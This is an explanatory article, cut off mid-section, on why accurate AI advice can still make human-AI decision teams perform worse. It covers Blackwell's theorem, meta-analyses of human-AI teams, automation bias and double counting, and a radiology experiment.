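# How accurate AI advice can still make human-AI teams perform worse

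## What it means for accurate advice to make a team worse

In human-AI decision-making, a software system makes a prediction or recommendation about a case, and a person who sees it decides what to do. Doctors read scans this way, some judges see a risk score when they set bail, and programmers review code that a model has already commented on. Accurate advice can make such decisions worse, though most people assume it will improve them or, at worst, leave them unchanged.

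In 2018 and 2019, six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island showed clinicians a pop-up alert for a random half of their patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The alert was almost never mistaken (of the 6,030 patients in the trial, 11 turned out not to have the injury), yet at two of the hospitals 15.6% of patients with alerts died within 14 days, against 8.6% of patients without them, as Wilson, Martin and colleagues found in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (2021). Across all six hospitals the death rates were equal, and the trial's authors treat the two-hospital result as a hypothesis for others to test. (The alert was also a fixed rule about a blood test, much cruder than a modern AI system, but the logic is the same however the advice comes about.)

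### Three results to compare

A *team* here means a person who decides with the AI's advice in view. Whether the advice helped or hurt depends on whether we compare the team's performance with that of the person alone or the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a pooled analysis of 106 experiments, uses two terms for the good outcomes. *Augmentation* means that the team does better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

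The two bad outcomes are easy to confuse, so they also need separate names. *Harm* means the team does worse than the person alone, and a *shortfall* means it does worse than the AI alone.

Suppose a radiologist and an AI system each answer the same yes-or-no question about 1,000 scans. Working alone, the radiologist gets 800 right and the AI gets 900 right. They are both right on 720 scans and both wrong on 20. On 180 scans only the AI is right, and on 80 only the radiologist is. Now put the AI's answer on the radiologist's screen, and assume that wherever the two agree, the answer stands. Everything then depends on the 260 scans where they disagree. Here are three radiologists, all with the same skill and the same AI:

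| Radiologist | Switches to the AI's answer when only the AI is right (180 scans) | Keeps own answer when only the radiologist is right (80 scans) | Team's correct answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 60 | 930 | Synergy |
| B | 90 | 50 | 860 | Augmentation, with a shortfall of 40 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 790 | Harm of 10, with a shortfall of 110 |

After seeing the AI's advice, Radiologist C changes 40 wrong answers to right ones and 50 right answers to wrong ones. In this example, advice is harmful when it causes more switches from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The team beats the AI alone if the radiologist corrects more of the AI's errors than the number of its correct answers the radiologist rejects. Radiologist A meets this condition by correcting 60 errors and rejecting 30 correct answers, but B corrects only 50 errors and rejects 90 correct answers.

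Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, build a formal theory on tallies of this kind. They list the eight combinations of right and wrong for the person's first judgment, the AI's answer and the final decision. They call C's 50 abandoned right answers "detrimental over-reliance", and the 140 scans on which C kept a wrong answer when the AI had the right one "detrimental self-reliance". Because C makes both errors, neither "trusts the AI too much" nor "trusts it too little" is a good summary. C lacks a way to tell the disagreements in which the AI is right from those in which C is right.

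Advice can also do harm when the team still outperforms the AI. If a specialist gets 900 scans right alone, an AI gets 800 right, and the two together get 850 right, the advice has led to 50 fewer correct answers than the specialist's own total.

The same patterns appear in real experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues describe work by Cabrera and colleagues, who ran the same experiment on several tasks with the AI's accuracy fixed at 73%. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was better than people alone (augmentation) but worse than the AI alone (a shortfall). People classifying photographs of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone (synergy).

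Which comparison matters depends on the available alternatives. Where law or ethics requires a person to decide, the AI can't decide alone, so a shortfall is a missed opportunity, while harm is a reason to switch the advice off. Where the AI could decide by itself, the shortfall is the performance lost by keeping a person in charge. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes this with the German verb *verschlimmbessern*, to make a thing worse by trying to improve it. The word suits a shortfall, but it would mislead as a description of radiologist B, who does better with the AI than without it.

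### What "accurate" means

Counting right answers is too crude a measure of accuracy for most real decisions. Four finer measures appear throughout the research.

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a test flags. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision Better?*, a review of kidney-injury prediction, describes an alert for intensive-care patients with a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 97.7%. Both figures are high, but a doctor looking at an alert wants to know how likely the injury is in that patient. This likelihood is the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, and it depends on how common the injury is.

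If 200 of 1,000 intensive care patients have a kidney injury, an alert with those error rates flags practically all 200 and about 18 of the other 800, so roughly 92% of its flags are true. At a clinic where 10 of 1,000 patients have the injury, the same alert flags all 10 and about 23 of the other 990, so only about 30% of its flags are true. A doctor who learned in intensive care to act on every flag would be wrong about most of them at the clinic.

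Sensitivity and specificity hold steadier as a condition becomes rarer, though they also move when the mix of cases does. (Large tumours are easier to find than small ones, so a detector's sensitivity depends on which tumours are in the sample.)

The percentage of correct answers can make a worthless program look better than a useful one. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and an AI that flags 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. That AI is right about 99.0% of people. A program that never flags anyone is right about 99.9%, though it finds none of the sick.

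Amin and colleagues also use the example to show that an AI that looks almost useless by itself can be very useful alongside a doctor. A single flag from this AI leaves only a 6.5% chance of disease, too low for most treatments. A single flag from a doctor who has the same error rates and works from separate evidence is just as weak, but if both raise a flag, the chance rises to 83.1%. Conversely, an AI that reads the same X-ray as the expert may score very well alone and add almost nothing. A benchmark of the AI alone is therefore a poor guide to what it will add to a team.

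A system that gives probabilities is *calibrated* if about 70% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 70% turn out true, and likewise for every other probability. This lets people take its probabilities at face value, but calibration alone doesn't make them useful. About 15% of hospital patients develop acute kidney injury, so a program that printed "15%" beside every patient's name would be well calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide whom to examine.

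All these measures depend on a set of cases and a standard for what counts as a true case. The usual criteria for acute kidney injury cover both a rise in creatinine (a waste product in the blood) and a fall in urine output. In the Connecticut and Rhode Island trial, hospital records of urine output were too patchy to use, so the alert relied on creatinine alone. Its near-perfect record was measured only against the creatinine criterion, so a patient who met only the urine criterion did not count as a miss.

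Neither criterion measures whether patients get better. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually judged human-AI teams by short-term performance on the task, and much less often by what happened to patients. "Accurate" always means accurate on particular cases and by a particular standard, and many problems start when people leave out the standard.

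### The argument that accurate advice cannot hurt

There is a strong argument that advice should never make a person perform worse, though there is also evidence against it. A person can always ignore advice, so anything they could have done without it is still possible. Advice can therefore only add options, and someone who chooses well among more options cannot expect to do worse.

In symbols, let Y be the truth about the case, H what the person already knows, and A the AI's advice. A decision rule d turns information into a decision, L is the loss when that decision meets the truth, and E is the average over cases. Then

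**min E[L(Y, d(H, A))] ≤ min E[L(Y, d(H))]**

where each minimum runs over every possible decision rule. The left side is the lowest average loss anyone could reach with the advice, and the right side is the lowest without it. The proof takes one line. Every rule that uses H alone is also a rule that uses H and A (it is one that never looks at A), so the minimum on the left searches a longer list. Note that this concerns averages. A particular patient can still come off worse from advice that was a good bet.

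The inequality is a special case of a theorem by David Blackwell. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) calls one source of evidence, or "experiment", more informative than another if a decision-maker using it can match any pattern of expected losses that the other allows, in any decision problem. According to the modern statement in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023), this holds exactly when someone could reproduce the poorer experiment's results by scrambling the richer one's with noise unrelated to the truth. A decision-maker who minimises expected loss then does at least as well with the richer experiment in every decision problem. The theorem applies here because erasing the advice, which turns "my knowledge plus the advice" into "my knowledge", is an extreme form of scrambling. Blackwell's 1951 paper proved the full equivalence only for a world with two possible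 states, and his *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) developed the theory further.

The argument also applies in reverse. A person can always ignore their own knowledge and follow the advice, so someone who used both as well as possible would, on average, do no worse than the AI. For that person, the argument rules out a shortfall as well as harm. In the scan example, a radiologist who ignored every AI answer would get 800 right, and one who accepted every AI answer would get 900. Any radiologist could follow either rule, so the best rule must get at least 900 right. Neither Radiologist B nor Radiologist C is using the best rule.

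Philosophers know the same result as a principle about free evidence. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves credits L. J. Savage and I. J. Good with showing that free information never has negative expected utility for someone who updates beliefs correctly. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler describes the standard reply to supposed counterexamples, which is that each involves a hidden cost of learning.

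People act on this reasoning without knowing the theorem. The review boards that approved the kidney trial let the researchers enrol patients without asking for their consent, partly because they judged an alert unlikely to affect anyone's welfare. The alert only gave clinicians information, which they could disregard.

### Six premises

The inequality in Blackwell's theorem compares the best possible decisions with the advice to the best possible decisions without it, and people in a hospital ward or a courtroom make neither. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) states that the theorem does not guarantee that more information won't hurt when a decision rule falls short of the optimum. Amin and colleagues express this as an identity that holds for several common ways of measuring loss. The team's gain over the person alone equals the most that the advice could have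 added, minus a penalty for using it imperfectly. The team does worse than the person alone when the penalty is larger than that potential gain.

Good reasoning does not guarantee that advice will improve decisions. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) construct a case in which a perfectly rational person makes worse decisions after receiving advice, because the advice leads that person to stop gathering evidence that takes effort to get. Stopping is rational because the saved effort is worth more to the person than the lost accuracy.

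So the argument needs several premises before it reaches a real workplace, and most of them correspond to a symbol in the inequality. If a premise fails, the guarantee lapses. Harm then becomes possible, which is a long way from certain: across several hundred recent papers, teams on average beat people working alone while falling short of the better of the two, as Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). The premises are these:

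1. **People weigh the advice correctly.** They give it the influence that its accuracy, and its overlap with what they already know, would justify, so that their actual rule is the one that reaches the minimum.
2. **Their own effort and skill stay as they were.** The same H stands on both sides of the inequality, which means that a person with an AI looks as hard and knows as much as a person without one.
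3. **Reading the advice costs nothing.** The left side has no term for the time and attention that the advice takes from other work.
4. **More accurate classification means better outcomes.** The loss L that developers measure, usually wrong labels, rises and falls with the loss that patients, defendants or customers bear.
5. **The prediction stays true when people act on it.** Y is a fixed fact about the case, and acting on the advice does not alter it.
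6. **The rest of the work stays the same.** The same people see the same cases under the same rules and staffing as before the AI arrived, since the inequality covers one decision and leaves out everything around it.

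## How often teams fall short, and short of whom

The first large count of how often human-AI teams fall short is the pooled analysis that supplied the terms augmentation and synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and kept only those that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They reported 106 experiments and 370 separate results, because many experimenters tried several versions of the AI or scored people in more than one way.

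On average, the human-AI teams did better than people working alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Much of the confusion about the study comes from mixing up these two findings.

### A common scale

Some of the experimenters counted correct answers, while others timed people or rated the quality of their work. To pool such results, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each one to *Hedges' g*, which expresses the difference between two average scores as a multiple of the usual spread between participants:

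**g = J × (team's average − baseline's average) / s**

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples exaggerating differences. The sign flips when lower scores are better, as with time or errors. If people alone average 70% correct with a standard deviation of 10 points, a team average of 76.4% gives a g of about 0.64. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

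On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (pooled g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the teams would score 6.4 points above people alone and 2.3 points below the better of the two.

Because g divides the difference in accuracy by the spread of scores, a three-point gain gives a larger g among specialists of nearly equal skill than among people of mixed skill. A hospital therefore can't tell from g alone how many more diagnoses its doctors would get right.

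### Who is better alone

The preprint of the study, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), has a supplement that splits the results by which party was stronger:

| Better alone | Results | Team against the person alone | Team against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | +0.73 | −0.53 |
| Person | 121 | +0.39 | +0.39 (the same comparison) |
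| All | 370 | +0.64 | −0.23 |

On average, teams outperformed people working alone, both in experiments where the person was stronger than the AI and in those where the AI was stronger. When the person was stronger, the average team also outperformed the AI alone. When the AI was stronger, the average team did worse than the AI alone, and these experiments account for the entire overall loss relative to the stronger partner.

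The headline figure of −0.23 is the average of these two groups, with −0.53 weighted by 249 and +0.39 by 121. If the proportions were reversed, the average would be about +0.09. The negative sign therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose to study. As AI systems overtake people at more tasks, more experiments will fall in the first row.

It isn't clear that teams overall did worse than the AI alone. Their pooled g against it was 0.30, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62.

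If a team's score were just the average of its two members' scores, it could never beat both. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that it matters whether the person or the AI is stronger because people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with the two tasks from the previous section. People were weaker than the AI on hotel reviews, where the team did worse than the AI alone, and stronger on bird photographs, where the team beat both.

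*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports the original experiment, in which 225 online workers, about 25 for each combination of task and condition, each labeled 30 items. The "AI" was a set of prepared answers. It was right on 95% of 20 ordinary items, 40% of five harder ones and 20% of another five, or 73% overall, though participants were told it was 90% accurate. Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's answers, and a third group also saw warnings on the ten hard items about how often the AI got that type wrong. Only the third group did significantly better overall than people working alone. The team figures of 69% for reviews and 90% for birds match this group's results, so they apply to advice given with warnings.

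In a third task, labelling satellite images, people scored about 90% alone, well above the AI. Being stronger than the AI is evidently not enough for synergy, since the advice produced no significant gain, with or without the warnings. Cabrera and colleagues attribute the lack of gain to how little room was left for improvement.

In the bird task, the AI usually confused two species of woodpecker. On those species, people who saw its answers without a warning did significantly worse than people with no AI. This harm was confined to a few photographs, and the overall score did not show it.

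### How common is harm?

Averages don't say how many teams did worse than a person alone, but the supplement allows a minimum to be worked out. Vaccaro and colleagues plotted 315 results from decision tasks scored by accuracy. The team fell below the better of the two in 175 of them (56%) and below the AI in 150 (48%). In the remaining 25, then, the team did at least as well as the AI and still fell below the better party, who must have been the person. So at least 8% of these results show harm, and probably more, since some of the other 150 teams may have fallen below the person too. (Some of the 25 may be down to chance, as the count takes no account of statistical significance.)

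A second estimate comes from how widely the results scatter. I² is the share of the variation between results that sampling error can't explain. It was 93.8% for the comparison with people alone and 97.7% for the comparison with whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Both values are extremely high, so the effect differed between experiments, and the pooled figure is the middle of a wide range.

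In the comparison with people alone, the true effects have an average of 0.64 and an estimated variance of 0.40, or a standard deviation of about 0.63. If they follow a bell curve, about 16% are below zero, which means the team does worse than people alone in roughly one set-up in six. The bell curve is an assumption, but the same calculation for the comparison with the better of the human or the AI alone puts 58% below zero, close to the 56% in the direct count.

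The figure of one in six may be too low, because small experiments reported larger gains over people alone than big ones did, a pattern that appears when disappointing results go unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared teams with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

Teams therefore usually perform worse than the better of the human and the AI. This happens in a modest majority of cases overall, and in a larger majority where the AI is stronger than the human. AI advice harms decisions in only a minority of cases, but often enough to matter. Any claim that a particular system does or doesn't harm decisions needs evidence from that system.

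### The same count with generative AI

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. The October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative systems and shares almost no studies with the earlier analysis. AI agents did nearly all the searching, screening, reading and extracting of numbers for the update. They started from a database search and twelve existing reviews, followed citations to reach 15,495 records, and ended with 420 papers and 1,955 results.

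Vaccaro and colleagues report that human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on much less evidence, only 171 results from 54 experiments, because the update also included experiments that never tested the AI by itself. Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. The update adds a second, nearly separate body of evidence that points the same way. The change from −0.23 to −0.35 does not show that teams are getting worse, since the intervals overlap and the tasks differ.

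It also suggests where to look for harm. Teams beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. Crowdworkers gained less than other participants. Gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis found that explanations made no detectable difference. The newer analysis treats all such patterns as hypotheses, because it tested many features one at a time and the features overlap from study to study.

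The automation seems to have worked reasonably well. An auditing agent built on a different company's model rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong numbers in the extracted results. The authors' own checks were equally small, and nobody has measured how many eligible studies the agents missed.

A greater worry is the quality of the studies behind the update. Several of the twelve starting reviews concern AI in education. Barshay (2026) reports in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* that an audit found serious flaws in that field's meta-analyses. The update took individual experiments from its reviews and pooled them itself, so mistakes in other people's pooling would not carry over, but weaknesses in the experiments would. Small experiments again showed larger gains over people alone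 than large experiments did.

### Dividing the work

In more than 95% of the systems in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 collection, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance.

In one study, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on its analysis of each patient, and the AI then produced the assessment. These assessments were right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, an AI classified an image when its confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted a person would have. People classified the rest, so they never had to decide whether to trust the AI's answer. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone.

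In the remaining experiment, people who edited an AI's summaries produced work rated 5.5 out of 7, while people who wrote their own scored 5.8 and the AI alone scored 4.7. Having the AI draft and a person edit sounds sensible, but it led to worse work than people produced alone, which counts as harm by the definitions used here.

The pooled g of 0.22 comes from only three experiments and could easily be due to chance. The 2026 update gives more support to the idea that dividing the work helps. Divided work was associated with larger gains over people alone and with better results relative to the stronger of the human and the AI. However, researchers who divide the work may also choose tasks that divide well, and only an experiment that assigns the arrangement at random would separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of the task.

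### Were the experiments unfair to people?

Participants may have done badly because they had no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with this feedback.

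Compared with the better of the human or the AI working alone, teams did somewhat better when people got this feedback (g = 0.12) than when they didn't (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Explanations may help mainly when people can check, case after case, whether the AI was right.

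No study in the collection varied feedback deliberately, so the link could have other causes. Berger and colleagues think the literature underestimates what teams can do. That may be true for work where people soon learn whether they were right. But they also note that people learn much less from late or noisy feedback. A doctor who sends a patient home, for example, may never hear what happened next. Experiments without feedback may be more realistic for jobs like that.

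### "Worse than either"

In the 2024 result, the average team beat people working alone by 0.64 and beat the weaker of the two, human or AI, by 1.14. The marketing site Martech Zone repeats a popular but wrong version of this result when it tells readers that "combining humans and AI produces worse outcomes than either working alone". The error arises from cases like the hotel reviews, where a team at 69% counts as a loss in the headline figure because the AI alone scored 73%, even though the team did 14 points better than people without the AI.

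Imprecise wording from MIT itself has contributed to the mistake. The university's press release, MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), correctly states that teams did better than people alone, but then adds that "either humans alone or AI systems alone" would have been more effective, which a reader can easily take to mean both. In another MIT Sloan article, Malone describes the combination as "statistically significantly worse", but the quotation doesn't include what it was worse than.

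Someone who believes this misreading will take AI advice away from people it was helping, even in jobs where the AI is not allowed to decide alone.

### What the averages leave out

A reviewer of an early version of the 2024 study objected that people stay involved in high-stakes decisions largely to catch rare and terrible errors, which barely affect average performance (*Peer Review Information*, Nature Human Behaviour). Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, four of them disastrous, while a team makes 40, one of them disastrous. The team is less accurate, but if a disastrous error does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the AI's errors do 416 units of harm and the team's do 139.

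In the published version, Vaccaro and colleagues accept the point and recommend measures that give more weight to more serious errors. But the reviewer's argument assumes that people catch the disastrous errors, and the woodpecker example is a reason to test that assumption before relying on it.

The 2024 analysis also excluded any task that a person or an AI could not do alone, so it doesn't cover work that only the two together can do. Nearly all the results in both analyses are task scores, and a correct label does not ensure that a patient recovers, as the kidney alerts showed. The experiments are also short. Thirty cases in one sitting can show how people weigh advice, but not how a year of taking it affects their skill or attention.

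## When people combine the advice with their own judgment badly

The argument that accurate advice cannot hurt depends first on people weighing the advice correctly. They can get this wrong in three ways. *Automation bias* means giving the AI's advice more weight than it deserves, and *automation neglect* means giving it less. *Double counting*, which economists call correlation neglect, means treating the advice as independent evidence when it rests partly on what the person already knows. For example, a doctor who sees a shadow on an X-ray and then gets a warning from an AI that analysed the same X-ray may treat the warning as a second reason for concern, even though both come from the same image.

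### What each error does to a decision

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, put all three errors into one formula:

**log-odds after the advice = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds before the advice)**

The odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. New evidence multiplies the odds by a factor, and taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. A perfect reasoner has b = d = 1 and gets the factor right. Automation neglect means b is smaller than d, and automation bias means b is larger than d.

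Suppose a doctor treats a patient whenever illness is more likely than not, and before the advice puts the odds at 0.5 (a 33% chance). If the AI's output is strong enough to quadruple the odds, they should rise to 2 and the doctor should treat. A doctor with b = 0.25 and d = 1 multiplies them by only 1.4, arrives at 0.7 and doesn't treat. The patient loses out, but the doctor wouldn't have treated without the AI either. Neglect moves a belief in the right direction and stops short, so whenever it changes a decision, a perfect reasoner would have changed it too. That is why automation neglect alone cannot make anyone worse off in this model than having no advice. (The proof needs d to be exactly 1, which means that people give their own view its due weight.)

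Automation bias makes people adjust too far in response to advice. Suppose the output should multiply the odds by only 1.5, raising them from 0.5 to 0.75, so the doctor should still not treat. A doctor with b = 2 instead multiplies the odds by 2.25, raising them to about 1.1, and treats a patient who would have been better off if the doctor had never seen the advice.

Double counting makes people multiply the odds by the wrong factor, and it can move a belief in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have some condition. A radiologist studies an X-ray and puts the chance at 60%, while an AI that analysed the same X-ray puts it at 40%. Compared with the base rate of 15%, the AI's 40% looks like evidence for the condition, strong enough to multiply the odds by 3.8. A radiologist who treats it as fresh evidence goes up to 85%. But the radiologist had already used that X-ray to reach 60%.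 The only new information is that the AI's estimate from the same image was lower, which may well be a reason to go below 60%.

### The radiology experiment

Agarwal and colleagues developed this model to explain an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and the rest were staff at a Vietnamese hospital group. They diagnosed past cases from a set of 324 Stanford patients and gave a probability for each condition. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. The researchers used a two-by-two design to vary whether the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the clinical history (doctors' notes, vital signs and laboratory results). The AI, an image classifier called CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and had no access to the clinical history.

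The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the consensus of five chest specialists. Its AUC was 0.85. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Statistically combining the AI's probability with the radiologist's gave an AUC of 0.88, so using both could do better than the AI alone.

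On average, the AI did not detectably improve the radiologists' accuracy. But seeing the clinical history cut their average error by 4%, so they could use another kind of extra information.

The radiologists did use the AI's advice, moving their own probabilities about 18% closer to its. They also took about 4% longer with the AI, so the loss of effort that the next section covers is an unlikely explanation. Their average performance stayed flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Their readings improved when the AI gave a probability near zero, but when it gave a middling probability, their readings and treatment decisions were worse than with no AI. The advice also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that a condition was absent.

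Double counting can produce those losses, though neglect alone can't. About 15% of the readings were positive by the specialists' standard. When the AI gave a figure between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, though a perfect reasoner would have lowered them. In the best-fitting version of the formula, radiologists treat the AI as independent evidence, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. A radiologist with those weights would go from 60% to 67% in the example above, a small step in the wrong direction.

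Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by how double counting would affect each one. In 22% of readings, it would push the radiologist the wrong way, and the advice raised the average error by 0.042, compared with an overall average error of 0.22. In 25%, it would push the radiologist the right way without overshooting, and the advice cut the error by 0.095. In the other 52%, it would push the radiologist the right way but too far, and the advice raised the error by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, the three effects add up to almost zero.

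Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI's probability was near zero. This doesn't fit the rival explanation that fear of lawsuits makes them willing to raise a probability but unwilling to lower one.

The evidence that the AI beat most radiologists is weaker than the evidence that its advice failed to help. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the study measured accuracy by closeness to the opinion of five specialists. When the researchers used the participants' own consensus as the standard instead, the AI ranked between the 43rd and 48th percentile, slightly below the typical radiologist, but the pattern of gains and losses held. The double-counting explanation also relies on a statistical model that the researchers had not preregistered.

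### Double counting with five gauges

Amin and colleagues derive an identity in which the effect of advice equals the most it could add minus a penalty for misusing it. They also work out when double counting makes the penalty larger than the possible gain, so that the advice lowers the team's performance.

In the model, a person estimates a number and incurs a loss equal to the square of the error. *Precision* is one divided by the variance of a source's error, and the precisions of independent sources add. The background knowledge has precision τ0, the person's own evidence has precision τH, and the AI's evidence has precision τA. The *overlap share* λ is the fraction of the AI's sources that the person already has.

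Suppose a forecaster is estimating the level of a river. Past records have a precision of 6. Each gauge has a precision of 1, which means a typical error of one metre. The forecaster reads four gauges, so τH = 4. The AI gives the average of those four gauges and a fifth gauge, so τA = 5 and λ = 4/5 = 0.8.

The forecaster's expected squared error is 1/(6 + 4) = 0.100. The AI's average, combined with the same records, gives an error of 1/(6 + 5) = 0.091. The AI has every gauge that the forecaster has, so the forecaster does best to adopt the advice outright, which would cut the error by 0.009.

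A forecaster who double counts treats the AI's average as five new gauges. The records get a weight of 6, the forecaster's own gauges 4 and the AI's average 5, which makes 15. But the four shared gauges have now gone in twice, so each carries a weight of 2 and the fifth a weight of 1. The expected squared error is each weight squared times the variance of its source, added up and divided by 15 squared:

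**(6² × 1/6 + 4 × 2² + 1²) / 15² = 23/225 = 0.102**

The team does worse than either the forecaster or the AI alone. The advice could have cut the error by 0.009, but misusing it adds 0.011.

Double-counting makes the estimate worse because the forecaster trusts the gauges too much relative to the records. Suppose the river is at its usual level, the four shared gauges all read a metre too high and the fifth is right. The forecaster alone would estimate 0.40 metres above normal, and combining the AI's average with the records would give 0.36 metres. A forecaster who counts the shared gauges twice would estimate 0.53 metres.

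The general rule takes a few lines of algebra. The person's errors and the AI's errors move together, with a covariance of λ/τH, and this adds a second term to the team's expected squared error:

**1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ0 + τH + τA**

Write S for τ0 + τH, so that the person alone has an error of 1/S and T = S + τA. The advice does harm when the team's error is larger than 1/S. Multiplying both sides by S and by T² gives

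**S² + SτA + 2λSτA > S² + 2SτA + τA²**

Cancelling the common terms and dividing by τA leaves the condition for harm:

**τA < (2λ − 1)(τ0 + τH)**

This matches the threshold in Amin and colleagues' proof. In the river example, the threshold is 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the AI's precision of 5 is below it. If the overlap is less than half, the threshold is negative, so the advice helps even someone who double counts completely.

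Automation neglect can offset the harm from double counting. If the forecaster gives the AI's average only 26% of its proper weight, the figure estimated for the radiologists, the error is 0.097, slightly lower than when working alone. In this example, the advice does harm only when that share exceeds 80%. A hospital that persuaded its doctors to trust an AI more, without showing them which of their information it also uses, could turn a small gain into a loss.

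Giving AI advice more weight helps when people's main mistake is neglecting it. In an experiment described in Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), researchers exaggerated an AI's confidence, for example by changing 70% to 80%. People judging paintings, sarcasm, landmarks and census questions became about 2 to 6 percentage points more accurate, because the AI was better than they were and they had been underusing it. The same exaggeration would be risky in radiology, where the AI and the doctor look at the same image.

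### What happens as the AI improves

A better AI doesn't necessarily overlap less with the person. If it improves by drawing more evidence from the same pool, it picks up new and familiar sources in roughly fixed proportions, so λ stays about the same while τA rises. For a forecaster with the same records and an evidence precision of 4, the model gives these thresholds:

| Overlap share λ | Team does worse than the person alone | Team does best of the three | AI alone does best |
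|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Never | τA below 6.6 | τA above 6.6 |
| 0.6 | τA below 2 | τA from 2 to 4.6 | τA above 4.6 |
| 0.8 | Always | Never | τA above 4 |

With an overlap of 0.8, the river AI can't have a precision above 5, because four-fifths of its gauges must be among the forecaster's four. Its advice therefore never gets good enough to help. In this example, the team is never the best of the three when the overlap is above 0.7. That cut-off depends on how much the person knows relative to the background records.

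With an overlap of 0.6, a hospital would find that advice from a weak early version of the AI made decisions worse, while advice from a later version improved them. With further improvement, the AI alone would do better than the team. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation will eventually be the better choice if AI keeps improving and people keep misusing it.

The model assumes that errors are bell-shaped and that the person fully double counts the shared information but otherwise judges both sources correctly. The overlap share, λ, can also change, for example if the AI gets a new kind of sensor or if people focus more on things it can't observe. Amin and colleagues leave measuring λ in real workplaces to future work, so its value isn't yet known for chest X-rays or bail hearings.

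### Why well-calibrated probabilities are not enough

Even people who reason perfectly need to know how the AI's errors relate to their own to combine its advice with their judgment well, and most people have no record of that. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows how much this knowledge matters.

Peng and colleagues consider two or more parties who answer yes-or-no questions, each giving calibrated probabilities. A fixed rule turns those probabilities into a single answer and is scored by how often that answer is right. The rule uses only the probabilities, so it has no data on when the parties tend to be wrong together. They prove that a rule is guaranteed never to do worse than the *least* accurate party only if it follows the same party practically every time. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following whoever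 is most confident will each do worse than every party in some situation.

Here is such a situation, with 120 cases:

| Person's probability | AI's probability | Cases | True cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 10 | 8 |

The person and the AI are both calibrated. Each gives 90% to 100 cases, of which 90 are true, and 40% to the other 20, of which 8 are true. Alone, each gets 102 cases right. They disagree on 20 cases, where averaging gives 65%, so the combined answer is yes. That answer is wrong in all 20, and the total falls to 92. Following the more confident party also gets 92 right.

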